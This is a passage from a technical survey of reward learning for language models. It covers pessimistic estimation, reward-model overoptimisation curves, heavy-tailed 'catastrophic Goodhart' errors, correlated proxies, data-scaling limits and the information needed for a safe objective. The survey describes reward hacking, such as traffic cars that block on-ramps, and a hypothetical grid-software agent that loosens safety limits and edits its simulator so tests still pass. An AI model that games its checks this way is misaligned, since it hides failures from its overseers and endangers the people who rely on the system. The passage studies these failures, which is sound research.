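Comparing A with B many times determines $w_2$ accurately, but the only evidence about $w_1$ is a single comparison of B with C. C is better, but annotators are noisy and choose B 27% of the time. When that happens, maximum likelihood makes $w_1$ as large as the paper's cap on the weights allows, and the policy picks A, which is one point worse than D. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large the number of comparisons $n$ is. The average error over the data still goes to zero as $n$ grows, because the misleading pair is only one of the $n$ comparisons.

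The example is somewhat artificial because it includes only one comparison of B with C, however large the rest of the dataset grows. If that pair made up even 1% of the data, $w_1$ would eventually approach its correct value. But every real dataset has some features that only a few examples test.

Their remedy is a pessimistic estimate. The learner considers all the weights reasonably consistent with the data, not just the best-fitting ones, rates each policy by the lowest value that any of them gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest rating. In the example, all of these weights give D a value of about 0.1, while some give A and B values well below zero, so with enough data the learner picks D.

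To see why pessimism helps, let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true average score and $\hat J(\pi)$ the learner's estimate of it. Suppose the learner picks $\hat\pi$, the policy with the highest estimate. The best policy $\pi^*$ can't have a higher estimate than $\hat\pi$, so

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)}_{\text{underrating of the best policy}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overrating of the chosen policy}}.$$

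With maximum likelihood, the learner must neither overrate the policy it chooses nor underrate the best policy by much, so the data need to cover whichever policy it ends up choosing, which nobody knows in advance. A pessimistic estimate is very unlikely to overrate any policy, so the only remaining error is underrating the best policy, and the data need to cover just that policy to keep the error small.

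The resulting guarantee depends on a coverage term,

$$\Lambda = \big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(x, \pi^*(x))]\big\|,$$

where $\phi(x, \pi^*(x))$ is the list of features of the best policy's answer to prompt $x$. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the two answers in a comparison differed on each feature, averaged over the dataset. If what distinguishes the best answers is a feature on which the compared answers differed by one unit in one comparison out of 10,000, then $\Lambda$ is about 100. The pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{(d+\ln(1/\delta))/n}$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

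Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. When $n$ is large enough, there are features for which every learning method, pessimistic or not, loses at least a constant times

$$\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

on some problem whose coverage term is no larger than $\Lambda$. Making $\Lambda$ ten times larger therefore multiplies the number of comparisons needed by a hundred, and no cleverer algorithm can avoid this in the worst case.

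These results hold for reward models that are weighted sums of fixed features. When the reward model is a neural network whose features also change in training, the bound on its error includes a term that doesn't vanish as $n$ grows, and nobody can run the pessimistic method exactly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalties for moving away from the starting policy have a similar effect, because they keep the assistant near answers that the data cover.

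### The overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiment on this problem, which measured how true quality changes as optimisation pressure increases. Human judgements would have been too expensive for so many measurements, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced them. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-$N$ or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

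The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ now standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting policy's gold score set to zero, these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. The best-of-$N$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak, returning to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

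Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, then tested it at $N = 60{,}000$, where it still matched the results. That makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so the gold score declined more slowly. More training data also helped, though less predictably. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

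The KL penalty stopped the policy sooner, but at any given divergence the gold score was no better than without a penalty, so the effect was much like ending training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-$N$ to produce the same improvement or damage, so KL divergence can't be used to compare optimisation pressure across methods.

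The shape of the curves gives some evidence about the kind of error involved. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the gold score and independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for high proxy scores then partly selects for high noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold score, each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of gold score on average, but more selection never lowers the expected gold score. A fall in the gold score must therefore have another cause. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation takes the policy outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

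The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what annotators choose and what people want.

Later work found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall in the score.

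Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimisation, and found weak evidence for it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives reason to doubt that. It tests language models that give their judgements as text, on a writing task. Models that reasoned before judging did better on static tests than those that gave only a verdict, but usually produced worse policies when used for training. Partly trained reward models sometimes worked better than fully trained ones. Larger reward models still helped, even when they were larger than the policy. The gold standard was again a learned model, so the results depend on one model's judgement of writing. But they fit the theory, because the static tests used familiar answers and training moved the policy away from them.

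### When a KL limit is not enough

A limit on KL divergence restricts how far the policy moves on average, which is a weaker restriction than a limit on $C$. A policy can make some rare answer a million times as likely while barely increasing the KL divergence, provided the answer stays very rare. This is harmless if scores stay within a narrow range, but not if rare answers can have enormous scores.

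Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the score as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Financial returns are a common example. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

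The construction moves a small probability, $c/t$, onto answers that score above $t$. Since these answers score at least $t$, they add at least $c$ to the average. The cost in KL divergence is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(\text{score} > t)}.$$

Suppose the score distribution is heavy-tailed, with the chance of a score above $t$ equal to $1/t^2$. With $c = 10$ and $t$ = 1 million, the new policy draws one answer in 100,000 from the extreme tail and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. If the chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10.

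If the huge scores come from errors and true value is light-tailed, a policy with a small enough KL divergence from the one it started from has almost the same true value. The KL penalty therefore limits real improvement but still lets the policy get huge scores from errors. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

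They also prove that if the errors and the true values are light-tailed and independent of each other, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the policy's true value without limit.

To find out which case applies, they tested two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 language-model answers looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, but a test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, but the string is so improbable that this would require a KL divergence of about 13. The search found no sign of the exploit, though it wasn't exhaustive and these are small, older models.

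The theorem also proves only that such policies exist, and training may never produce them. A developer can rule them out by capping the scores. Capping works badly where real outcomes are heavy-tailed, because a trading system with capped rewards is penalized no more for a very large loss than for a loss at the cap.

Heavy-tailed scores aren't always harmful, either. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that best-of-$N$ can keep improving with them if correct answers dominate the extreme scores.

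With light-tailed, independent errors, true value should keep rising, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true value. This dependence can do harm even when the errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but makes large random errors on middling ones. Nearly all the highest scores then go to middling answers with large errors in their favor, so selecting harder doesn't find the excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues also say that the reward models in the earlier experiment may have had heavier tails than the two they tested.

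### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Defining what has gone wrong in these cases is harder than it looks. Bad results alone are not enough, because optimising the opposite of the true reward also gives terrible results, and nobody would choose that reward in good faith. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from what makes a flawed reward look reasonable. They call a reward function a correlated proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive across the situations and actions that a base policy produces. In RLHF, the base policy would be the starting policy. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy.

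In one simulation, a few autonomous cars help manage traffic on a highway. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on average speed learns to block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic moving freely while the cars on the ramps are stuck indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so such cases had almost no effect on the original correlation.

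Under this definition, a policy isn't reward hacking if it does at least as well as the base policy, even if it improves much less than its proxy score suggests. The proxy may also be wrong by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely reaches. A learned reward model will usually qualify as a proxy if it does well on new data of the same kind as its training data, so passing that test offers little protection against reward hacking.

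Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. If both improvements are in standard deviations under the base policy,

$$\text{true improvement} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy improvement} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) is the average ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, minus one, where the average is over actions drawn from the new policy. Because $C$ is set by the largest ratio, $\chi^2$ is at most $C-1$.

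Suppose that $r$ is 0.9, that proxy scores follow a normal distribution, and that the new policy gives only a top-scoring fraction of the base policy's answers. If it keeps the top half, the bound guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.40 standard deviations. The guarantee rises to 0.59 for the top fifth, then falls to 0.50 for the top tenth and 0.18 for the top twentieth. For the top hundredth the bound is −1.9, so even a correlation of 0.9 can't rule out a large loss. The bound covers only the worst case, and the real result may be much better. A developer also can't compute $r$ exactly without knowing the true reward.

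KL divergence grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it penalises very unusual behaviour far less than $\chi^2$ does. In an RLHF experiment where a larger reward model served as the true reward, the base policy scored 16.4. Optimising a smaller reward model without any penalty lowered the score to 9.2. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and the best $\chi^2$ penalty to 16.9, but the difference between the two penalties is too small to prove much.

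In tasks with many steps, a penalty's effect also depends on whether it compares individual decisions or the situations they lead to. In another simulation, a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step keeps every decision close to the base policy's, but over time the patients' glucose levels move far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences between individual decisions gave no improvement over the base policy, while penalizing differences in the glucose levels that patients reached did much better. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they differ for an agent whose actions affect the situations it meets later, since many small changes in its decisions can add up to situations that the base policy almost never reached.

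## How far does more data of the same kind shrink the gap?

Under the basic bound, a hundred times as many comparisons cuts the allowance on average error to a tenth. An assistant that picks its answers by score improves much more slowly, because very good answers are rare. Suppose answer quality is normally distributed and the developer has a perfect judge. On average, the best of 100 answers is about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. A learned reward model can't beat a perfect judge, so more data can at most bring its picks closer to these figures.

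### What selection gains from more comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the best achievable improvement depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, and on a limit $K$ on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Their model has a large pool of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$. The starting policy chooses among suitable answers without regard to reward, and whoever picks the pairs for comparison doesn't know the rewards either. Any policy's average improvement $\Delta$ over the starting policy then satisfies

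$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof derives a limit from $K$ and a limit from $M$, and whichever is smaller applies.

The KL limit comes from the amount of KL divergence needed to shift a normal distribution upwards. For every positive $t$, a standard inequality gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A KL divergence of 8 therefore allows an improvement of at most four standard deviations, even if the developer knows every true reward.

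The data limit comes from counting the answers that the comparisons cover. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and on average at most $2pM$ of those suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the overall average. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of about $2pM$ normal draws, or an average answer if all of those are below average. On average, that choice is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$ better than an average answer.

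If $p$ is 1%, 100,000 comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and 10 million allow at most 4.9. Doubling the first limit to 7.8 would take about 800 trillion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a simple method comes close to this limit. It compares every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, so 100,000 comparisons rank 447 answers completely. For each new prompt, it draws up to $e^K$ of the ranked answers that suit the prompt and returns the highest-ranked one. For a fixed $p$, as $M$ and $K$ grow, the improvement falls short of the upper limit by a factor of at most $\sqrt{2}$. Noisy Bradley-Terry labels don't change the form of the result, because each ranked answer is compared hundreds of times and the share of comparisons it wins is a fairly reliable score.

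The two limits are about equal when $K$ is $\ln(pM)$, so the paper recommends letting the KL budget grow at that rate. Ten times as much data would justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one could let the policy exploit the reward model's errors.

The formula gives an upper limit on improvement and doesn't measure how far the learned function is from the intended one. Improvement would slow down in this way even if the learned function were exactly right, as with the perfect judge. The formula also doesn't rule out harm, since a policy that uses its data poorly can end up worse than it started.

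### The experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues repeated the setup of Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation experiment at a larger scale. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the annotator. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, generated 600 answers to each with a 4-billion-parameter model, and paired the answers to get 300 comparisons per prompt. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons.

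The test used 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For every proxy, the researchers applied best-of-$N$ with many values of $N$ and recorded the highest average gold reward across those values. They then fitted four curves to the results from ten 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, each curve being a constant plus a multiple of some function of $M$. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for.

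| Function of $M$ | $R^2$ | Growth of the function from 600 to 300,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 | 1.4 times |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 | 2.0 times |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 | 22 times |
| $M$ | 0.571 | 500 times |

The experiment is good evidence that the gain grows roughly logarithmically, but much weaker evidence for the square root. Over this range, $\sqrt{\log M}$ plotted against $\log M$ is almost straight, and never strays from the line joining its ends by more than about 4% of the total rise. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, a statistical test found no difference between the two curves. When the researchers added realistic noise, which flipped about a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted these small proxies slightly better. For the two larger sizes with noiseless labels, the tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$.

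The agreement with the theory is also a little surprising, because the experiment breaks some of the theory's assumptions. True rewards are normally distributed in the model, but the gold scores for all four test prompts sampled were skewed, with a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. More importantly, the policy in the model gains nothing from answers that nobody compared. In the experiment every test answer was new, so all of the improvement came from generalisation. The model accounts for generalisation only through $p$, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylised measure of how well preference data carry over between prompts.

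Choosing among 8,192 answers, the limit on $N$, gives a KL divergence of about 8. If $p$ were 1, the formula's data limit would pass that value at about 1,500 comparisons, and more data would stop raising the ceiling. The measured peak was still rising at 300,000 comparisons, which fits the formula only if $p$ is below about 0.5%. Nobody has measured $p$ independently, so the shape of the curve supports the formula as a description but doesn't confirm the mechanism behind it.

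The results are probably better than a developer would get. The annotator was a model whose judgements counted as correct by definition. Instead of training a policy, the researchers either picked the best answer from a sample or reweighted the sampled answers to imitate RLHF with a KL penalty. They also used gold scores on the test prompts to find the best $N$, and a developer doesn't have those scores. They always increased the amount of data by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer collects more comparisons on the same prompts.

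Evidence from human choices is more mixed. *WorldPM* (2025) reports on reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, trained on about 15 million preferences from public forums. The models got consistently better at spotting deceptive features in answers as data and model size increased. Scores on tests of factual knowledge improved only in the larger models. Scores on tests of subjective preference, which were based on the opinions of a limited number of people or AI judges, showed no scaling trend. One plausible reason is that more forum data can't teach a model the tastes of a few particular judges, though it may teach the model to recognise a misleading answer.

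### The cost of rare cases

Suppose the developer wants to measure a fixed reward model's error on the drug-dose questions, which make up thirty of every 100,000 comparisons. With thirty held-out drug-dose comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 99% confidence only that the measured error is within 0.30 of the true error, a bound so wide that it is almost useless. Getting within 0.03 takes about 3,000 drug-dose comparisons, or about 10 million comparisons in total if the developer keeps sampling in the same way.

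Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, analyses how rarity combines with weak labels. A fraction $\alpha$ of prompts are hard cases, and the labels on them are only slightly informative: they lean one way or the other by $\varepsilon$, so that a 60-40 split corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Labels on all other prompts are coin tosses. The learner has to work out which of two possible reward functions is the true one, and they differ only on the hard cases. Choosing the wrong one costs $\gamma$ in average reward. If something flags the hard cases, a majority vote on their labels brings the expected loss down to $\eta$ after about

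$$\frac{1}{2\alpha\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{\gamma}{\eta}$$

prompts.

For the drug questions, with $\alpha = 0.0003$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, reducing the expected loss to 1% of $\gamma$ takes about 770,000 prompts. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples this to about 3 million. Only about 230 of the 770,000 prompts are about drug doses, and only those need labels. Most of the effort therefore goes into collecting prompts until enough of these rare cases turn up, and a developer who can find or write drug questions avoids it.

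The paper's subtitle is "Why the Gap Always Wins", but its own lower bound doesn't support that. The bound says that any learner with $n$ queries loses at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon) \approx 8\varepsilon^2,$$

on one of the two reward functions. This shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. In the drug example it is about 2% of $\gamma$ at 100,000 queries and less than a hundred-billionth of $\gamma$ at a million.

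This working paper calls for some caution. Gaikwad describes simulations but reports no results from them, and the figures are placeholders. One definition is also hard to reconcile with the proofs. Labels favour the truly better action with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ under one reward function and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ under the other. If the better action also changes between the two, the reversals cancel out, and no number of queries can tell the reward functions apart. The proofs assume that the labels differ. The $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ rate doesn't depend on this paper, though. Telling a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from one that lands heads 40% of the time takes a number of tosses proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, and if only a fraction $\alpha$ of tosses use the coin, it takes $1/\alpha$ times as many.

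Real datasets have many kinds of rare case. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, each making up one prompt in a million, so that together they account for 1% of use. A sample of 100,000 comparisons would have no examples of about 9,000 of them, a million comparisons would miss about 3,700, and 10 million would miss almost none. This improvement in coverage can lower the average error by at most one percentage point, because the rare kinds make up so little of total use.

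One example of each kind may not be enough either, and may even do harm. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a single comparison involving a poor answer can lead many preference-learning methods to a very bad policy, even when the data cover the good answers well. As in Zhu and colleagues' example with four answers, the cause is a noisy label on a pair that annotators compared only once. More data of the same kind will correct that particular error. But language-model answers hardly ever repeat, so a larger sample also brings in new answers, some with unusual features that appear in only one comparison.

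### How much information a safe objective needs

Rare cases matter more when a system is capable enough to seek them out. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely pursue it. They consider objectives that score outcomes, regardless of the actions that led to them. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected score. The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment.

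Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two reference points. The contemporary value is the best a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or what people want. For example, a humanoid robot with a randomly initialised network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is what people get when a highly capable agent optimises an objective unrelated to their preferences. For example, a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The paper assumes that this is much worse than the robot on the floor, and it defines performance as catastrophic if it falls below some threshold between the two values.

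Their toy case shows why a safe objective needs so much information. Each outcome is safe with probability 1%, independently of the others. The environment sorts the outcomes at random into $L$ groups, and only one group, also chosen at random, is reachable. The agent brings about the highest-scoring outcome in that group. Since the designer sets the scores without knowing which group will be reachable, the top-scoring outcome in every group has to be likely to be safe.

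With an uninformed objective, the top outcome in a group is safe 1% of the time. Raising that to 50% takes at least

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33$$

bits of information about the designer's preferences. This is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads half the time and one that does so 1% of the time. Because outcomes are independent, information about one group doesn't help with another, so the designer needs $2.33L$ bits. Concentrating on a few groups doesn't reduce the total for the same average safety, because each further increase in a group's safety costs more bits than the last.

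In the general theorem, the attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Let $p_{\text{att}}$ be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If rewards are independent across outcomes, an objective that keeps expected performance at or above the threshold $V^\dagger$ must carry at least

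$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big)$$

bits. Here $d$ is the same divergence between two coins, $\bar V$ is the primordial value and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of performance around it. With an attainability of $10^{-9}$, a threshold of 0.5 and 0.01 for $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits.

A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, and less if the label is noisy. In this example, an objective that carries 100,000 bits can raise expected performance from 0.01 to at most about 0.011. A hundred times as many labels could raise it to about 0.024. Both figures are far below the threshold of 0.5, though the larger dataset would look like a great improvement if judged by average error.

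Information about preferences from any source counts toward the bound, including labels, hand-written rules and ordinary text. 2.3 billion bits is only about 290 megabytes. Language models train on far more text than that, and some of it is about what people want. So whether the bound is prohibitive depends on how large the real figure is.

Marklund and colleagues think a safe objective would require a very large amount of information. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, with an objective that penalises outages and rewards passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. To prevent these shutdowns, the agent loosens the limits and modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can rule out any one trick after noticing it, but there are too many possible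 tricks to list in advance. They suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the preferred ones turn out to be unreachable.

The terabyte figure is doubtful, because picking out a safe outcome can take far less information than describing one exactly. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, identifying a safe one takes about seven bits, however long its full description is. It would take terabytes only if about one outcome in $2^{10{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ were safe. The fraction could be that small, since almost all arrangements of the world's matter are useless to people. But that assumes something about which outcomes a capable agent would consider, and the theorem doesn't imply it.

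### Are the values of different outcomes independent?

The theorem's strongest assumption is that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Hanneke and colleagues use the same kind of independence to prove that some classes of reward functions are unlearnable. For a learner that trains on $m$ prompts with $k$ answers each, their proof uses at least $4mk^2$ pairs of answers, where the correct choice in each pair is independent of the others. With 100,000 prompts and two answers each, that is at least 1.6 million pairs, far more than the training data can determine.

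Human preferences share structure, so some can be inferred from others. In de Font-Reaulx's example, nobody needs a demonstration to work out that people don't want scorpions in their bedrooms. *WorldPM* also gives evidence of this. After training on forum preferences, its models learned better from other datasets of human preferences, with gains of more than 5% on many tests. In the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, the proxies improved the answers to 128 new test prompts, which would have been impossible if the value of each answer were independent of the rest.

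Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version of the theorem. They divide outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same value and the values of different cells are independent. An agent therefore generalises perfectly within a cell and not at all between cells. The bound has the same form, except that $p_{\text{att}}$ is now the attainability of the most attainable cell.

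They argue that this hardly helps. If similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same environments, a cell is no easier to reach than any single outcome in it, and the billions of bits remain. Their example assumes the extreme case, in which either every outcome in a cell is reachable or none is.

That step determines the answer. Suppose instead that a cell has a billion outcomes, each reachable with probability $10^{-9}$ independently of the others. The chance that at least one is reachable is then about 63%, and the bound drops from 2.3 billion bits to about 3.7. Neither extreme is realistic, but large cells make the paper's assumption harder to believe. "The grid keeps running within its safety limits" covers very many detailed histories, and if circumstances rule out one of them, many others probably remain possible.

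The bound also depends on the single most attainable cell. If the agent can reach the cell "the agent does nothing and life goes on as before" in almost every environment, then $p_{\text{att}}$ is close to 1 and the minimum is again only a few bits. This fits the fact that an objective requiring only inaction should be easy to specify. It is harder to specify an objective that requires something new and valuable, such as a cure for a disease, and rules out disastrous ways of getting it.

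The evidence for generalisation, however, comes mostly from ordinary answers to ordinary questions. A very capable agent would look for outcomes unlike anything people have judged, where patterns from familiar cases are least reliable. Values might be closely related across familiar outcomes but nearly independent across strange ones, in which case the theorem would apply mainly to the strange ones. No experiment has measured how quickly the relationship weakens as outcomes become less familiar.

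The theorem also excludes information that the agent could get from the world itself. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives three reasons why the current world reveals something about people's preferences. People have long arranged it to suit themselves, they continue to do so, and evolution has fitted their preferences to it, which is why they want oxygen and live where there is some. An agent that noticed this would need less from its designer. The paper also replaces the contemporary value with the value that people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and then measures a catastrophe by how far the agent undoes the benefits already present in the world. By this measure, a robot that knocks over a vase has done harm but hasn't caused a catastrophe.

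### Limiting capability

Even an objective that carries very little information can be useful to an agent that doesn't optimise it too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. The agent starts from the policies that look best without any information, and a KL penalty keeps it close to them. For any information budget above zero bits, there is an objective within that budget and a level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that some starting policies are better than others in at least some of the situations the agent might face.

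To prove this, they build an objective by shrinking the true reward and adding random noise. Heavy shrinking leaves very little information. At zero pressure, expected performance then rises at a rate of

$$\eta \times \text{(average variance in true value among the starting policies)},$$

where $\eta$ is now the factor by which they shrank the reward. This rate is positive, so a small amount of optimisation must help. The result matches the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves.

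The guarantee is weak, however. If $\eta$ is tiny, the initial rate of improvement is tiny too. The theorem assumes that the noise averages zero and is unrelated to the true reward, so it doesn't cover a reward model that systematically favours harmful policies, which can make things worse from the first step. It also doesn't specify how much pressure is safe for a given number of bits. The rule that $K$ should grow like $\ln(pM)$ applies only to one simple model of answer selection, and it depends on $p$, which nobody knows.

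KL penalties and early stopping also limit how much good a capable system could do, which is why Marklund and colleagues would prefer an agent that keeps learning about people's preferences after deployment. Their theorems assume an agent that knows its environment and deliberately maximises a fixed objective. Developers usually freeze a system's parameters before deploying it, and the frozen system doesn't explicitly optimise anything. They leave open whether such a system might still behave as if it did.

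## What would remain wrong with unlimited data?

If a developer collected unlimited comparisons from the same source, sampling error would disappear, and a flexible enough reward model would predict annotators' choices as well as possible. Its scores could still be wrong, because several scoring functions may predict the same choices, and the choices may misrepresent what people want.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

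Researchers first met this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system watches somebody act and infers the reward function behind the actions. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given way of acting is optimal. The set always includes the function that gives every outcome zero, because every way of acting is optimal under it. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward function.

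Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward changes nobody's choices. Neither does potential shaping, which gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Along any course of action the additions cancel, apart from $-\Phi$ of the starting situation. Every plan from the same starting point therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best plan remains the best in any environment.

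Other ambiguity is harmful. For example, a doctor might have to choose between giving a patient a drug and doing nothing. In the doctor's hospital, the drug leads to recovery half the time and heavy sedation the other half.

| Outcome | Reward function A | Reward function B |
|---|---|---|
| Drug, then recovery | 3 | −1 |
| Drug, then heavy sedation | −1 | 3 |
| No drug, no change | 0 | 0 |

Under both functions the drug is worth 1 point on average and doing nothing is worth 0, so a doctor with either function gives the drug every time. A second hospital gets a purer version that always leads to recovery. This version is worth 3 points under function A and −1 under function B, while doing nothing is still worth 0. A system that inferred B from a perfect record of the first hospital would withhold a cure, and a longer record would not have helped.

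Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for harmful ambiguity. Let $f(R)$ be everything that unlimited data would reveal if $R$ were the true reward function, and let $g(R)$ be whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward function, such as the best policy in some environment. The ambiguity is harmless if

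$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of reward functions. Functions A and B pass this test if the system will work only in the first hospital, and fail it if the system will also work in the second.

They also point out that ambiguity in one quantity carries over to everything computed from it. The doctor's choices depend only on the average reward of each action, and A and B agree on those averages. Watching a less reliable doctor who sometimes picks the worse action therefore doesn't help if the chance of a slip depends only on the same averages. A single question about whether recovery or heavy sedation was the better result would distinguish A from B, and so would watching the doctor work in the second hospital. But the doctor's behaviour in the training environment gives no information about the reward for an outcome that no action there can produce.

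### Means mistaken for ends

Having people compare outcomes directly settles the doctor's case. But people judge an outcome partly by what they expect to follow from it, and a learner that overlooks this can make serious mistakes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes the taste and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

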